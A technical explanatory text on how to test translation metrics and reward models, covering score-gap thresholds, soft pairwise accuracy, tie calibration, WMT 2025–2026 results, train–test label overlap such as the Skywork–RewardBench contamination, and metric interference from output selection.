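Kocmi and colleagues tested their thresholds on 1,414 system pairs from the 2022 and 2023 data of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the yearly competition for translation metrics. They converted each score gap into an expected agreement rate and compared it with the actual rate among the 300 most similar pairs, which amounts to drawing a reliability diagram. Agreement generally rose as expected, but people agreed with COMET-22 more often than the thresholds predicted, and with an older reference-free COMET metric much less often.

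Those pairs came from only 237 system entries, so each system appears in about 12 pairs. Pairs that share a system, like pairs that share a prompt, aren't independent, so a tester who wants error bars should resample whole systems rather than individual pairs.

Kocmi and colleagues claim only that a difference of 0.56 points in COMET-22 is as reliable as a difference of 2.34 points in BLEU, not that it means 80% agreement everywhere. Even that equivalence is uncertain on new data, since two COMET metrics moved in opposite directions in their test.

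BLEU's thresholds also depend on how closely the two systems are related. For a baseline and an improved version from the same team, a lead of 2 BLEU points meant about 90% agreement with human judgments. For unrelated systems, it meant about 55%, barely above chance. The curve for all pairs together gives 77%, which understates agreement for related systems and greatly overstates it for unrelated ones. CometKiwi handled both kinds of comparison well. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU or ChrF to compare unrelated systems.

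Language made less difference. Agreement was similar for translation into and out of English. Agreement for pairs involving Chinese, Japanese or Korean was also similar with CometKiwi, but it differed with ChrF.

The thresholds may be partly out of date. Across all gap sizes, people agreed with CometKiwi on 84.3% of the system pairs from 2019–2021 but on only 74.5% of those from 2022–2023. BLEU's agreement fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. The thresholds could still hold if agreement fell only because newer systems are closer in quality, which makes the score gaps smaller. They are too low if people now agree less often at the same gap, because of new domains or a new rating method. Kocmi and colleagues mention all these explanations but can't determine how much each contributed. Almost none of the systems they studied were large language models, which now do much of the world's machine translation.

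### Soft pairwise accuracy

Translation researchers call system-level ranking accuracy "pairwise accuracy". It gives a metric full credit for picking the right system, whether the lead is small or large. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also checks whether the metric is about as certain as the human raters.

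They measure certainty with p-values from a permutation test.

1. For each sentence in the test set, they randomly swap the two systems' scores or leave them in place, then calculate the average difference.
2. They do this 1,000 times.
3. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead.

A p-value near 0 is strong evidence for the first system and one near 1 is strong evidence for the other. A value of 0.5 favours neither. They run the test once on the human ratings and once on the metric's scores, then calculate

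SPA = average over system pairs of (1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|)

If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.30, both favour the same system, but the metric is much less certain, and soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) is 0.72. If the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.01, the metric is far more certain than the raters, and SPA is 0.56. Pairwise accuracy is 1 in both cases. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, just either side of 0.5, pairwise accuracy is 0, while SPA is 0.90.

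SPA's extra detail makes it easier to tell metrics apart. With 14 systems there are 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values, and the useful ones lie in the upper half. On English-to-German data from 2022, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics 11 different scores, while SPA gave each metric its own. SPA also raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163, out of 210 comparisons. Over six test sets, that number rose by an average of 31%. SPA's results also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the systems or sentences.

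These gains in precision don't show that SPA ranks the metrics correctly. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking, which makes this hard to check.

### Why a p-value is not a confidence

The main objection to p-values is that they depend on the size of the test set. Kocmi and colleagues used CometKiwi to score three pairs of systems on samples of increasing size. The average gap between the systems' scores stayed about the same, but the p-value kept falling. A developer who tests on enough sentences can therefore get a statistically significant result for a difference that no reader would notice.

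SPA has the same weakness. The earlier pair, with p-values of 0.02 for humans and 0.30 for the metric, scored 0.72. If the test set were 16 times as large, with the same averages and spread of scores, the human p-value would fall to almost zero and the metric's to about 0.02. The pair would then score 0.98, even though the metric hadn't changed. On a large enough test set, nearly every p-value is close to 0 or 1, so SPA becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy.

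Matching p-values is also different from calibration. A p-value is the chance of seeing such a large lead if the two systems were equally good, not the chance that people will disagree with the metric. Thompson and colleagues describe it only as an approximate level of confidence. SPA can reward overconfidence because it uses the absolute difference between p-values, which isn't a proper scoring rule, unlike the squared difference in the Brier score. Suppose people have a firm preference in every pair, with a p-value of 0 or 1, and a metric picks their preferred system 70% of the time. If the metric's p-values always correspond to 70% confidence, it is calibrated and its SPA is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If its p-values are always 0 or 1, it is overconfident, but its SPA is 0.70.

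Score-gap thresholds still depend partly on test-set size. Microsoft's dataset has about 450 segments per system on average, and Kocmi and colleagues found that gaps varied more on samples of under 500. A lead of 0.85 points on 100 sentences is therefore weaker evidence than their table suggests. A significance test shows whether a lead could be due to chance in which sentences were chosen, while a threshold shows how often people agreed with leads of that size. Developers need both, and Kocmi and colleagues recommend reporting them along with the gap itself.

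### Ties between single translations

Two translations of the same sentence often get exactly the same score, though two systems almost never have the same average score. In the 2022 English-to-German data, experts gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, usually because they found no errors in either one. The judge model GEMBA-GPT-4 tied 70% of pairs. MetricX, a neural metric that predicts ratings to many decimal places, tied 0.7%.

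The rank correlations that WMT used at the time treated ties so differently that GEMBA-GPT-4 came first out of 18 metrics by one version and fifteenth by another. Deutsch and colleagues replaced them with an accuracy that gives credit for ties:

accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + pairs correctly called ties) / all pairs

On its own, this formula is unfair to MetricX, which can't score much above 47% if it hardly ever predicts a tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration. They tried every score gap in the data as a cutoff, counted any smaller gap as a tie, and kept the cutoff that gave the highest accuracy. MetricX then reached 60.5%, the best result, and GEMBA-GPT-4 57.3%. A metric that predicted a tie for every pair would have scored 53.4%. Despite its name, tie calibration doesn't test whether a metric's confidence matches how often people agree.

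The procedure uses the same human labels to choose the cutoff and to measure accuracy, so it overestimates accuracy. To see how much this mattered, Deutsch and colleagues chose BLEURT-20's cutoff on 2021 data and applied it to 2022 data, and vice versa. For English-to-German translation, accuracy changed by only about 2% (relative). For Chinese-to-English, the cutoff didn't generalize between years. Experts had given tied scores to 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, so the best cutoff for 2021 produced almost no ties.

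Deutsch and colleagues defend tie calibration as a fair way to compare metrics because it gives each metric its best cutoff. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the accuracy figures are higher than a user should expect on new text, where the share of ties is unknown. Some researchers also doubt the ranking. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) covers only whole systems, partly because other researchers have found tie calibration unreliable.

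### What the 2025 competition found

WMT's 2025 competition used SPA for whole systems and accuracy with tie calibration for single segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports results for 48 metrics and judge models on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems each. For most pairs, human annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0 to 100. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The last column shows the score lead that gave an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference in the human ratings, again on a 100-point scale.

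| Scorer | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 6.1 |
| Claude 4, prompted as a judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | 3.7 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.78 |
| ChrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 2.8 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | 3.0 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 1.7 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 4.8 |

GPT-4.1 was best at ranking whole systems but only average on single segments. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares a translation's meaning with a reference, came first on segments. ChrF and BLEU, which many researchers had dismissed, did better than COMET-22 at both levels. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and point out that the source texts were longer and deliberately harder than in earlier years, and that the languages were more varied. Replacing SPA with pairwise accuracy hardly changed the scores, but it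 sorted the metrics into 10 statistically distinct groups instead of 20.

The segment-level figures for judge models are hard to interpret. One baseline sees only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. Its accuracy of 0.193 should equal the share of pairs that people rated as ties. Ranking the translations at random, without ties, would score about 0.40, so Claude 4 did worse than chance. One likely reason is that a judge that uses few grades produces many ties, and tie calibration can add ties but not remove them. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176, although tie calibration should have guaranteed at least 0.193. Missing or unusable replies might explain that.

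Lavie and colleagues calculated the leads in the last column by fitting a curve that can only rise as the score gap grows. They tested these cutoffs on held-out tenths of the system pairs and judged them reliable, with a precision of 86–92% for BLEU. But the held-out pairs involve the same systems as the rest, so the test doesn't show whether the cutoffs will work for next year's systems.

The score difference needed for people to agree with a metric may not carry over from one dataset to another. In Microsoft's data, 80% agreement required a difference of 2.34 points for BLEU and 0.53 for CometKiwi. The 2025 thresholds are 3.0 for BLEU and 4.8 for CometKiwi. Some increase is expected because the new thresholds require people's preference to be statistically significant, whereas the old ones only required it to match the direction of the score difference. But this stricter condition applies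 to both metrics, and BLEU's threshold rose by about a quarter while CometKiwi's became nine times as large. CometKiwi was also barely better than guessing on the 2025 systems, with an SPA of 0.526.

A lead can also be statistically significant on the metric's own scores but too small to be significant on human ratings. A BLEU lead of 0.87 points had an 80% chance of being significant on BLEU's own scores, but the lead had to reach 3.0 points for the same chance on human ratings. Researchers who rely only on the metric's significance test would therefore report many improvements that human ratings don't confirm.

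BLEU's results also depend on the quality of the reference translations. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where the human reference was clearly the best translation with pairs where it ranked in the middle. BLEU's system-level score was 0.151 lower with the weaker references. The score for GPT-4.1, which didn't use references, differed by only 0.030.

Many scorers also missed complete failures, such as Serbian translations written in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer could identify translations that people had rated below 10, using F1, which balances missed failures against false alarms. For Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86%, GPT-4.1 scored 74%, and GEMBA-v2, a judge that did well at ranking systems, scored only 29%. The scorers' figures are optimistic because each scorer used the cutoff that worked best on the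 test labels.

### How the choice of systems changes the ranking

Some of the 2025 translation systems had used automatic metrics in training, for instance as reward models, which makes those metrics less reliable for scoring their output (Goodhart's law). Lavie and colleagues repeated the test using mainly general language models and public translation services, which probably hadn't been trained with metrics. COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU, whose score barely changed. GPT-4.1 still ranked first. CometKiwi improved only from 0.526 to 0.551, so training against metrics can't be the main reason it scored poorly. Many neural metrics, including COMET-22 and CometKiwi, were also trained on ratings from earlier WMT competitions.

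Shayegh and colleagues distinguish adequacy, or how well a translation conveys the source's meaning, from fluency, or how natural and grammatical it is. They used five WMT test sets from 2023 and 2024 in which experts had marked and classified the errors in each translation. In 26–33% of system pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. The ranking by all errors together matched the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs and the fluency ranking on 76%. One reason is that the systems differed much more in adequacy than in fluency, so a metric could do well by tracking adequacy alone.

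To balance adequacy and fluency, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the existing translations. The first system takes the most adequate translation of every segment, the second takes the next most adequate, and so on. They built another set the same way for fluency, then tested 13 metrics on both sets together.

The larger version of CometKiwi ranked first in pairwise accuracy on the original systems (88.9%) but seventh on the artificial ones (80.5%). A version of MetricX that Shayegh and colleagues trained themselves rose from seventh to third. They attribute these changes to CometKiwi's stronger leaning towards adequacy. When one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, CometKiwi scored the more adequate one higher 78% of the time, against 58% for their MetricX. But a metric they trained only on adequacy errors also rose, from fourth to first, so the balance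 between adequacy and fluency doesn't explain every change in the ranking.

The result from Shayegh and colleagues means that a score-gap threshold depends on the kinds of differences in the data used to set it. A threshold set on systems that differ mainly in adequacy may overstate how often people will agree when two systems differ mainly in style. Shayegh and colleagues don't present the artificial ranking as the correct one, and no real developer has a system that always produces the third most fluent translation.

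### The 2026 measures

WMT changed both its human ratings and its measures in 2026. WMT (2026) lists 21 language pairs and three main tasks: marking errors, predicting quality scores and detecting error-free segments. Annotators now see three translations of the same text at once, mark minor and major errors, and then score each translation. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) ties those scores to practical descriptions. For example, a translation that scores 85 or more needs little or no proofreading, and one that scores 20 or less is unusable. According to *In the Blind* (2026), 383 annotators marked more than 560,000 errors in the output of 48 systems.

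*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, gives the official measures for WMT's score-prediction task. WMT still uses a version of SPA for whole systems, but for single segments it has replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which DiIanni and Deutsch introduced in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025). The overall result is the average of the two measures.

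PDP takes pairs of translations of the same text and calculates the ordinary correlation between two sets of differences:

PDP = correlation between (metric score of A − metric score of B) and (human score of A − human score of B)

A metric does well if the gaps between its scores grow with the differences people see. It needs no cutoff for ties, because a small gap lowers the correlation only slightly when people rate two translations equally. But extreme cases can dominate a correlation, so a few translations in the wrong language could strongly affect the result.

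PDP depends more on gap sizes than accuracy does, but like other correlations, it doesn't distinguish the small-gap scorer from the large-gap one. SPA doesn't either, because multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the permutation test's p-values.

A score gap is easier to explain when the scores come from counting errors. Under the WMT (2026) rules for the error-marking task, an optional quality score drops by 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A 10-point gap between two translations can therefore mean one extra major error or four extra minor ones. The developer still has to measure how often people agree with that gap.

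Detecting error-free segments avoids the optimism of tie calibration because participants can't fit their cutoffs to the human ratings. Under the WMT (2026) rules for score prediction, participants also submit a cutoff above which their scores mean "error-free". The deadline was 2 August, about a month before WMT expected the human ratings to be complete. WMT grades the resulting yes-or-no labels with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guesses. This measure treats a score just above the cutoff the same as one far above it, so it tests a single decision rather than the full range of a scorer's confidence.

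## Testing a scorer trained on the same human labels

COMET-22 and CometKiwi were trained on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions, and WMT then tested them on new ratings of much the same kind. Developers of reward models often go further and test on a held-out part of the dataset they trained on. Good calibration in such a test means the scorer's confidence matches these raters' choices on this kind of text, but it may not match other people's choices. Label overlap is any sharing between the labels used to train a scorer and the labels used to test it.

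### What training and test labels can share

| What they share | What it inflates | Split that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Agreement on memorised verdicts | Remove every test item from the training data |
| Prompts or source texts | Agreement that depends on having learned the answer to one prompt | Keep all texts for a prompt on one side of the split |
| Raters and guidelines | Agreement with these people's habits and rules | Test on other raters with other instructions |
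| Systems that wrote the texts | Rankings based on a system's recognisable style | Hold out whole systems |
| The model that produced the labels | Agreement with that model's mistakes | Test on human labels |

Test pairs that were also in the scorer's training data can hide overconfidence as well as raise accuracy. Suppose a scorer gives every verdict 90% confidence, and people agree with 70% of its verdicts on new pairs. If a fifth of the test pairs were in its training data and it gets all of those right, the measured agreement rate is 76%, and the scorer looks overconfident by 14 points instead of 20.

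Shared prompts matter most when a prompt has one right answer. A reward model trained on four solutions to an arithmetic problem can learn the final number and recognise it in a fifth solution, without being able to judge solutions to other problems. Shared systems allow a similar shortcut. If one system wrote most of the preferred training texts, a scorer can learn to favour its phrasing, which works until a weaker system writes in the same style.

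A random split by item only prevents the training and test sets from sharing items. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes test data for reward models from the original validation splits of two preference datasets, because developers usually leave those splits out of training. This makes shared items less likely, but a validation split normally comes from the same annotation project as the training split, so the raters and their instructions are the same.

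### Two pools of raters

Suppose a test consists of pairs of equally good answers that differ in length. Raters in pool A pick the longer answer 70% of the time, and raters in pool B pick it 50% of the time. A reward model trained on pool A's choices assigns a 70% probability to the longer answer being picked.

| | New pairs, pool A | New pairs, pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 50% |
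| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The reward model is perfectly calibrated for pool A and 20 points overconfident for pool B. On pool B, its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a scorer would get by always predicting 50%.

Splitting the data by item can't reveal this, because pool A will still pick the longer answer 70% of the time on new prompts, answers and systems. Holding out individual members of pool A doesn't help if they all share the tendency. Fitting a correction on pool A's labels doesn't help either, because those labels show no error to correct. A test set that mixed the two pools equally would show 60% agreement, which is not the rate for either pool.

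The pools needn't differ in taste. Pool A's instructions might ask for thorough answers and pool B's for concise ones.

### Better judgement or knowledge of the raters

MetricX-25, Google's entry in the 2025 WMT competition, shows how much of this overlap a careful developer can avoid. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter language model on two kinds of public WMT ratings. Direct assessment scores, from 2015 to 2023, are 0-to-100 ratings given mostly by non-experts. MQM scores, from 2020 to 2023, come from professional translators who mark errors, with a minor error generally counting 1 point and a major one 5. The team used the 2024 ratings to choose the best version of the model, then entered it in the 2025 competition.

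The competition therefore tested MetricX-25 on ratings from a new year, but not on a new rating method. The 2025 raters used MQM for some language pairs and ESA, which combines marked errors with an overall rating, for others. The input to MetricX-25 includes a label, "MQM" or "ESA", for the kind of score it should predict, so its developers evidently think a metric needs to take the rating method into account.

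They also trained one version of the metric only on direct assessment scores and another only on MQM scores, which gives a rough idea of how much it helps to train on scores collected with the same method as the test ratings. On the 2024 MQM ratings for English to German, the MQM version had a segment-level accuracy of 54.7%, compared with 50.4% for the direct assessment version. Its lead was 1.9 points for Japanese to Chinese and 0.3 for English to Spanish. On the ESA ratings, which use the same 0–100 scale as direct assessment, the MQM version was 0.5 points behind. At the system level, the direct assessment version did at least as well as the MQM version, even on MQM ratings.

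This comparison has several limitations. Direct assessment covers nearly 50 language pairs and MQM only seven, the raters differ in expertise as well as method, and each version was trained only once. The 2024 ratings were also used to choose the versions. Training on WMT ratings didn't guarantee success in 2025, when COMET-22 and CometKiwi both ranked whole systems less well than BLEU did.

The overlap was larger in a summarisation test by Gehrmann. SEAHORSE is a collection of over 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages, and one of its questions is whether a summary is attributable to its source article. Gehrmann gave several large language models the human raters' instructions and asked them that question about 7,793 test summaries. The best model had a correlation of 0.50 with the human labels, compared with 0.59 for an older, dedicated metric fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's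 own training labels.

The fine-tuned metric may have scored higher than the judge models because fine-tuning made it better at spotting unsupported claims. It may also have learned how these raters applied their instructions, such as whether they accepted a rounded figure as attributable. The judge models had the written rules but no record of how raters applied them. Gehrmann suggests that annotation artefacts, or quirks in the labels, may be one reason for the judge models' lower scores.

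The agreement figures fit either explanation. The judge models matched the human labels on 70–74% of summaries, about as often as SEAHORSE's raters agree with one another (73%). A scorer can exceed that rate by predicting the label that raters in the pool usually give, and it could do so through better judgement or through familiarity with the pool. The judge models could also answer only yes or no, which would lower their correlation with the human labels relative to the fine-tuned metric's if that metric gave graded scores.

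Gehrmann reports that other researchers have found that judge models outperformed dedicated metrics in similar tests, and concludes that the question remains open. A new group of raters could help settle it by labelling a few hundred of the same summaries under separately written instructions. If the fine-tuned metric kept its lead, the evidence that its judgement is better would be much stronger.

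### Scorers that can't see what they would need

In 2024, Perrella and colleagues built three "sentinel" metrics, each lacking information needed to judge a translation. One receives only the translation, one only the source text and one only the human reference. According to DiIanni and Deutsch, all three were trained on WMT's direct assessment and MQM ratings for 2017 to 2022.

The download page for the translation-only version of Sapienza NLP's *MT Sentinel Metrics* gives an example with two lines from *The Wizard of Oz*. "There's no place like home" scores 0.54, and the line about not being in Kansas anymore scores 0.30. The example has no source text, so the scores can't reflect how well either line translates one.

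DiIanni and Deutsch ranked the sentinels among the metrics of the 2024 competition. Depending on the measure, the translation-only sentinel placed between 6th and 16th, and the source-only sentinel between 13th and 25th. The source-only sentinel can't prefer one translation of a text to another, but harder texts tend to get worse translations. Its scores therefore correlate with human ratings when a measure pools translations of different texts, but not when the measure compares translations of the same text.

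The translation-only sentinel's success is harder to interpret. Some of it is legitimate, because clumsy or ungrammatical output can be recognized without the source. But the sentinel may also have learned what weak systems' output looked like in earlier years.

The same idea works for reward models. In the two-pool example, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with pool A on 70% of pairs, as often as the reward model does. Running that rule would show a tester, without any labels from pool B, that the reward model had learned nothing beyond length on these pairs. It wouldn't show whether other people share pool A's preference for length.

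### The Skywork overlap

Shared prompts were found in the training data of a prominent reward model in 2024. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used about 82,000 preference pairs to train a model that led the RewardBench leaderboard. People labelled only 17% of the pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the remaining 73%.

Nathan Lambert, who helps maintain RewardBench, reported the overlap on GitHub (as natolambert) in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His program compared the prompts in the two datasets and counted any shared run of seven or more words as a match. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, about four fifths of them in mathematics and code, and for 5,402 training prompts.

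Most of these came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B generated, including the prompts. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the prompts, though he couldn't trace each one. If so, the benchmark prompts got into the preference data because Llama reproduced them from its training data, not because someone copied them in.

Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained their two models. The scores rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller. They suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. The overlap was in the prompts. Llama had written the answers and ArmoRM had ranked them, so the models had not seen RewardBench's answers or labels through this route. The retraining used a small validation set to decide when to stop, which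 may account for some of the gain.

The correction was incomplete, since 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the training data. Liu and colleagues removed those matches too, and the scores barely changed, so this overlap didn't noticeably inflate ranking accuracy. They didn't measure its effect on calibration.

Other datasets had the same problem. Preference 700K, a popular mixture, contained matches for 800 RewardBench prompts. Lambert added a warning to the leaderboard for models known to have used the Skywork data, but models can be flagged this way only if their developers disclose what they trained on.

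A search for shared text also misses overlap that comes from a developer's decisions. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, which ranged from 87.6 to 93.8, and kept the best. When they filtered the training data further, the larger model scored 96.8. They wrote that they couldn't tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

A word-for-word search also misses paraphrases. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) points out that a language model can easily reword a prompt, and that changing "A)" to "a." or shuffling the options can be enough to hide a multiple-choice question. Wang was suspicious of the next Skywork models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model can beat a 70-billion-parameter one on all but two benchmarks. The developers trained the best model in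 the series on about 40 million preference pairs, which they did not release.

Without the data, Wang looked for signs of overfitting in the model's behaviour. In one part of JudgeBench, every prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters from 154 pairs. This shouldn't change which answer is right, but the 40-million-pair model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other models from the same team lost 4.6 to 5.9 points.

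The extra loss comes to about 12 to 14 pairs, so chance could explain part of it. Wang treats the result as only a possible sign of overfitting. Another comparison suggests that overlap can enter through the base language model. After training on the same preferences, the version based on Llama 3.1 averaged 6.4 points higher than the version based on Qwen3 across seven benchmarks. Llama's original training data may have included benchmark text, or Llama may just be a better starting point for this task.

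The most direct way to avoid overlap between training and test data is to collect new prompts. RewardBench 2 uses newly collected human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench. That drop doesn't measure overlap, because RewardBench 2 also uses four-way choices, which make it harder.

### When models supply the labels

When the same language model has labelled both the training and test data, a scorer can do well by copying that model's mistakes. Labelling the test data with a different language model is a weak solution if judge models tend to make the same mistakes.

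*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers to questions in eight Indian languages. In the main comparison, three people and five judge models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the same 1,182 answers. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

| Criterion | Two judge models | Two people | A judge model and a person |
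|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judge models agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but their agreement with people was only 58% of that level. The figure was 66% on hallucinations and 88% on task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check. The gap was wider on a second dataset, which contained answers to health questions. When judge models chose between two answers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.45 with one another and 0.13 with people.

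Averaging several judge models didn't solve the problem, because the average moved towards what the models had in common. Training on human labels helped only a little. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on labels from the health dataset, with no questions shared between training and test. The models started using the full range of scores that people used, but their correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. A scorer can therefore still agree poorly with human ratings when its training labels come from the same source as the test labels.

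Gehrmann's summarisation test shows how much this could distort a calibration figure. Two of the judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict on 89% of summaries. A scorer that reproduced GPT-5's verdicts with 89% confidence would look perfectly calibrated when tested against Gemini's labels, but would be overconfident by 15 to 19 points when tested against the human labels.

### Metrics that helped to choose the outputs

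Overlap can also come from the texts being tested. Many translation systems generate several candidates and use a metric to select one. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, for example, the metric scores each candidate against the others, and the system outputs the one with the highest average score. If the same metric is then used to rank systems, the ranking partly reflects how extensively each system searched for high scores.

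Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this "metric interference". They call it direct when a metric selects the outputs and indirect when the metric shapes the system earlier, for instance by filtering the training data. They tested both, mainly on English-to-Chinese translation.

For the indirect case, they trained small language models, each on 80,000 translation examples chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by one of three metrics. Nearly all the metrics gave higher scores to models trained on metric-selected examples than to the one trained on random examples, so the improvement was probably real. But each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores couldn't show which metric had made the best selection.

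Direct interference was stronger. Pombal and colleagues had a translation model generate 20 candidates per text and used COMET-22 to choose among them. The chosen translations scored 1.16 points higher on COMET-22 than the model's ordinary output, but 3.48 points lower on ChrF. By the thresholds in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, people should agree with each metric more than 90% of the time when the difference is that large. The two metrics favor different outputs, so at least one of these predictions must be wrong. Pombal and colleagues expect that interference inflated the COMET-22 gain.

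Developers often try to avoid the problem by choosing outputs with one metric and evaluating them with another. This works only if the second metric has different faults. Most neural translation metrics are trained on similar ratings and have similar designs, so they tend to share faults. When Pombal and colleagues chose outputs with BLEURT, the relationship between COMET-22 and ChrF scores on single texts shifted in much the same way, though less. Two judge models also behaved like neural metrics. Choosing outputs with either one raised that judge's scores for the outputs and lowered the scores from translation metrics.

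In WMT's 2024 competition, a system that used COMET-22 to choose its outputs ranked first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings.

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct for interference. They used translations by systems that had not relied on a metric to learn to predict a text's COMET-22 score from its scores on several other metrics. They then replaced the affected system's COMET-22 scores with these predictions. Across all comparisons involving the 2024 system, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) was 0.828 with or without the correction. In comparisons with the strongest rivals, the correction raised SPA from 0.678 to 0.685. Switching to another single metric did no better than keeping COMET-22.

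In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organised the competition, similarly warned that their provisional ranking could favour systems that use metrics to select their outputs. The ranking combined three trained metrics with two judge models. The organisers had included the judge models partly to reduce this bias, but found that some participants had used the same judge prompt as a reward model. Human ratings were to replace the provisional ranking.

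The two kinds of scorer diverged widely on English to Egyptian Arabic. GPT-4.1, as a judge, gave its highest score to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A larger version of CometKiwi scored Gemini's translations below those of a model with 8 billion parameters, and Gemini came eighth overall. Interference could explain this if the systems ahead of Gemini had used metrics like CometKiwi. But GPT-4.1 may also have been biased, since it gave its second-highest score to its own translations.

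Human evaluation removes only part of the problem, because the organisers couldn't afford to have people rate every system. They used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair, with some places reserved for smaller open models. A system tuned to the metrics therefore had a better chance of being chosen. This selection also left few human labels that can show a metric underrating a good system, because systems that the metrics scored poorly were less likely to be rated by people.

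### When learning the raters' standard is the aim

Matching one pool of raters is a problem only if the scorer is meant for other people. Gehrmann argues that a reward model's data should reflect the preferences of its intended audience, and that raters' preferences can vary considerably with their culture and experience. Labels from outsiders would be the wrong test for a scorer built around one organisation's policy.

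In the two-pool example, a developer whose users resemble pool A should leave the reward model as it is. Lowering its confidence to 50% to suit pool B would make it 20 points underconfident for those users. Similarly, a translation agency whose clients judge quality as WMT's professional translators do has good reason to want a metric trained on those translators' judgments.

This is a good argument, and it limits what a failure on pool B proves. But shared items, prompts or systems are still a problem, because they inflate the result even for pool A. The developer must also say which pool the calibration figure describes. Paid raters are often only stand-ins for a product's users, so a developer who relies on the argument should check that the two groups make similar choices. If only one of two scorers was trained on pool A, comparing them on pool A shows which is better for that pool, but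 is only weak evidence of which scores text better in general.

### A procedure for testing despite overlap

1. **Search for overlap.** The tester records where each training and test label came from, including the prompt, the system, the rater, the instructions and any model that helped with labelling. A search for shared runs of seven or more words finds copied text, and a search for prompts with similar meanings can catch paraphrases. The tester should also ask whether the developers used the benchmark to choose settings. If the training data are secret, the tester can alter an irrelevant feature of the test, as Wang did with the repeated letters, and compare the loss of accuracy with that of similar models.

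2. **Hold out raters and years.** The tester keeps all texts for a prompt together, then retrains the scorer with one rater, one system or one year left out at a time. If agreement drops for the missing rater, the scorer had learned that person's habits. Any choice of settings should use an earlier year than the final test.

3. **Add sentinel baselines.** The tester trains simple scorers on the same labels but gives them only the response, only the prompt or only the length. The full scorer should beat them on both ranking accuracy and the Brier score. If it doesn't, the test offers no evidence that it can judge the text.

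4. **Collect a small set of fresh labels under another protocol.** New raters with independently written instructions label new pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap between confidence and agreement, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

pairs needed ≈ 0.25 × (2.8 / gap)²

Detecting a gap of 20 points takes about 50 independent pairs, a gap of 10 points about 200, and a gap of 5 points about 800. An afternoon's labelling should therefore be enough to detect the difference between pools A and B.

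If possible, some of the original raters should label the fresh pairs too. If the scorer's confidence is too high for both groups, the new texts are the likely cause. If it matches the original raters but not the new ones, as in the two-pool example, the cause is the raters or their instructions. Giving a few of the new raters the old instructions helps show which. The tester should also check how well the new raters agree with one another, because careless labels lower the agreement rate of any scorer that does better than chance.

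## Ranking accuracy on unfamiliar text

A scorer can agree with its original raters on text like its training data and still rank other text badly. Distribution shift means that the texts, tasks or raters in use differ from those in the training data. Each kind of shift needs its own test, because a tester who changes everything at once can't tell which change lowered ranking accuracy.

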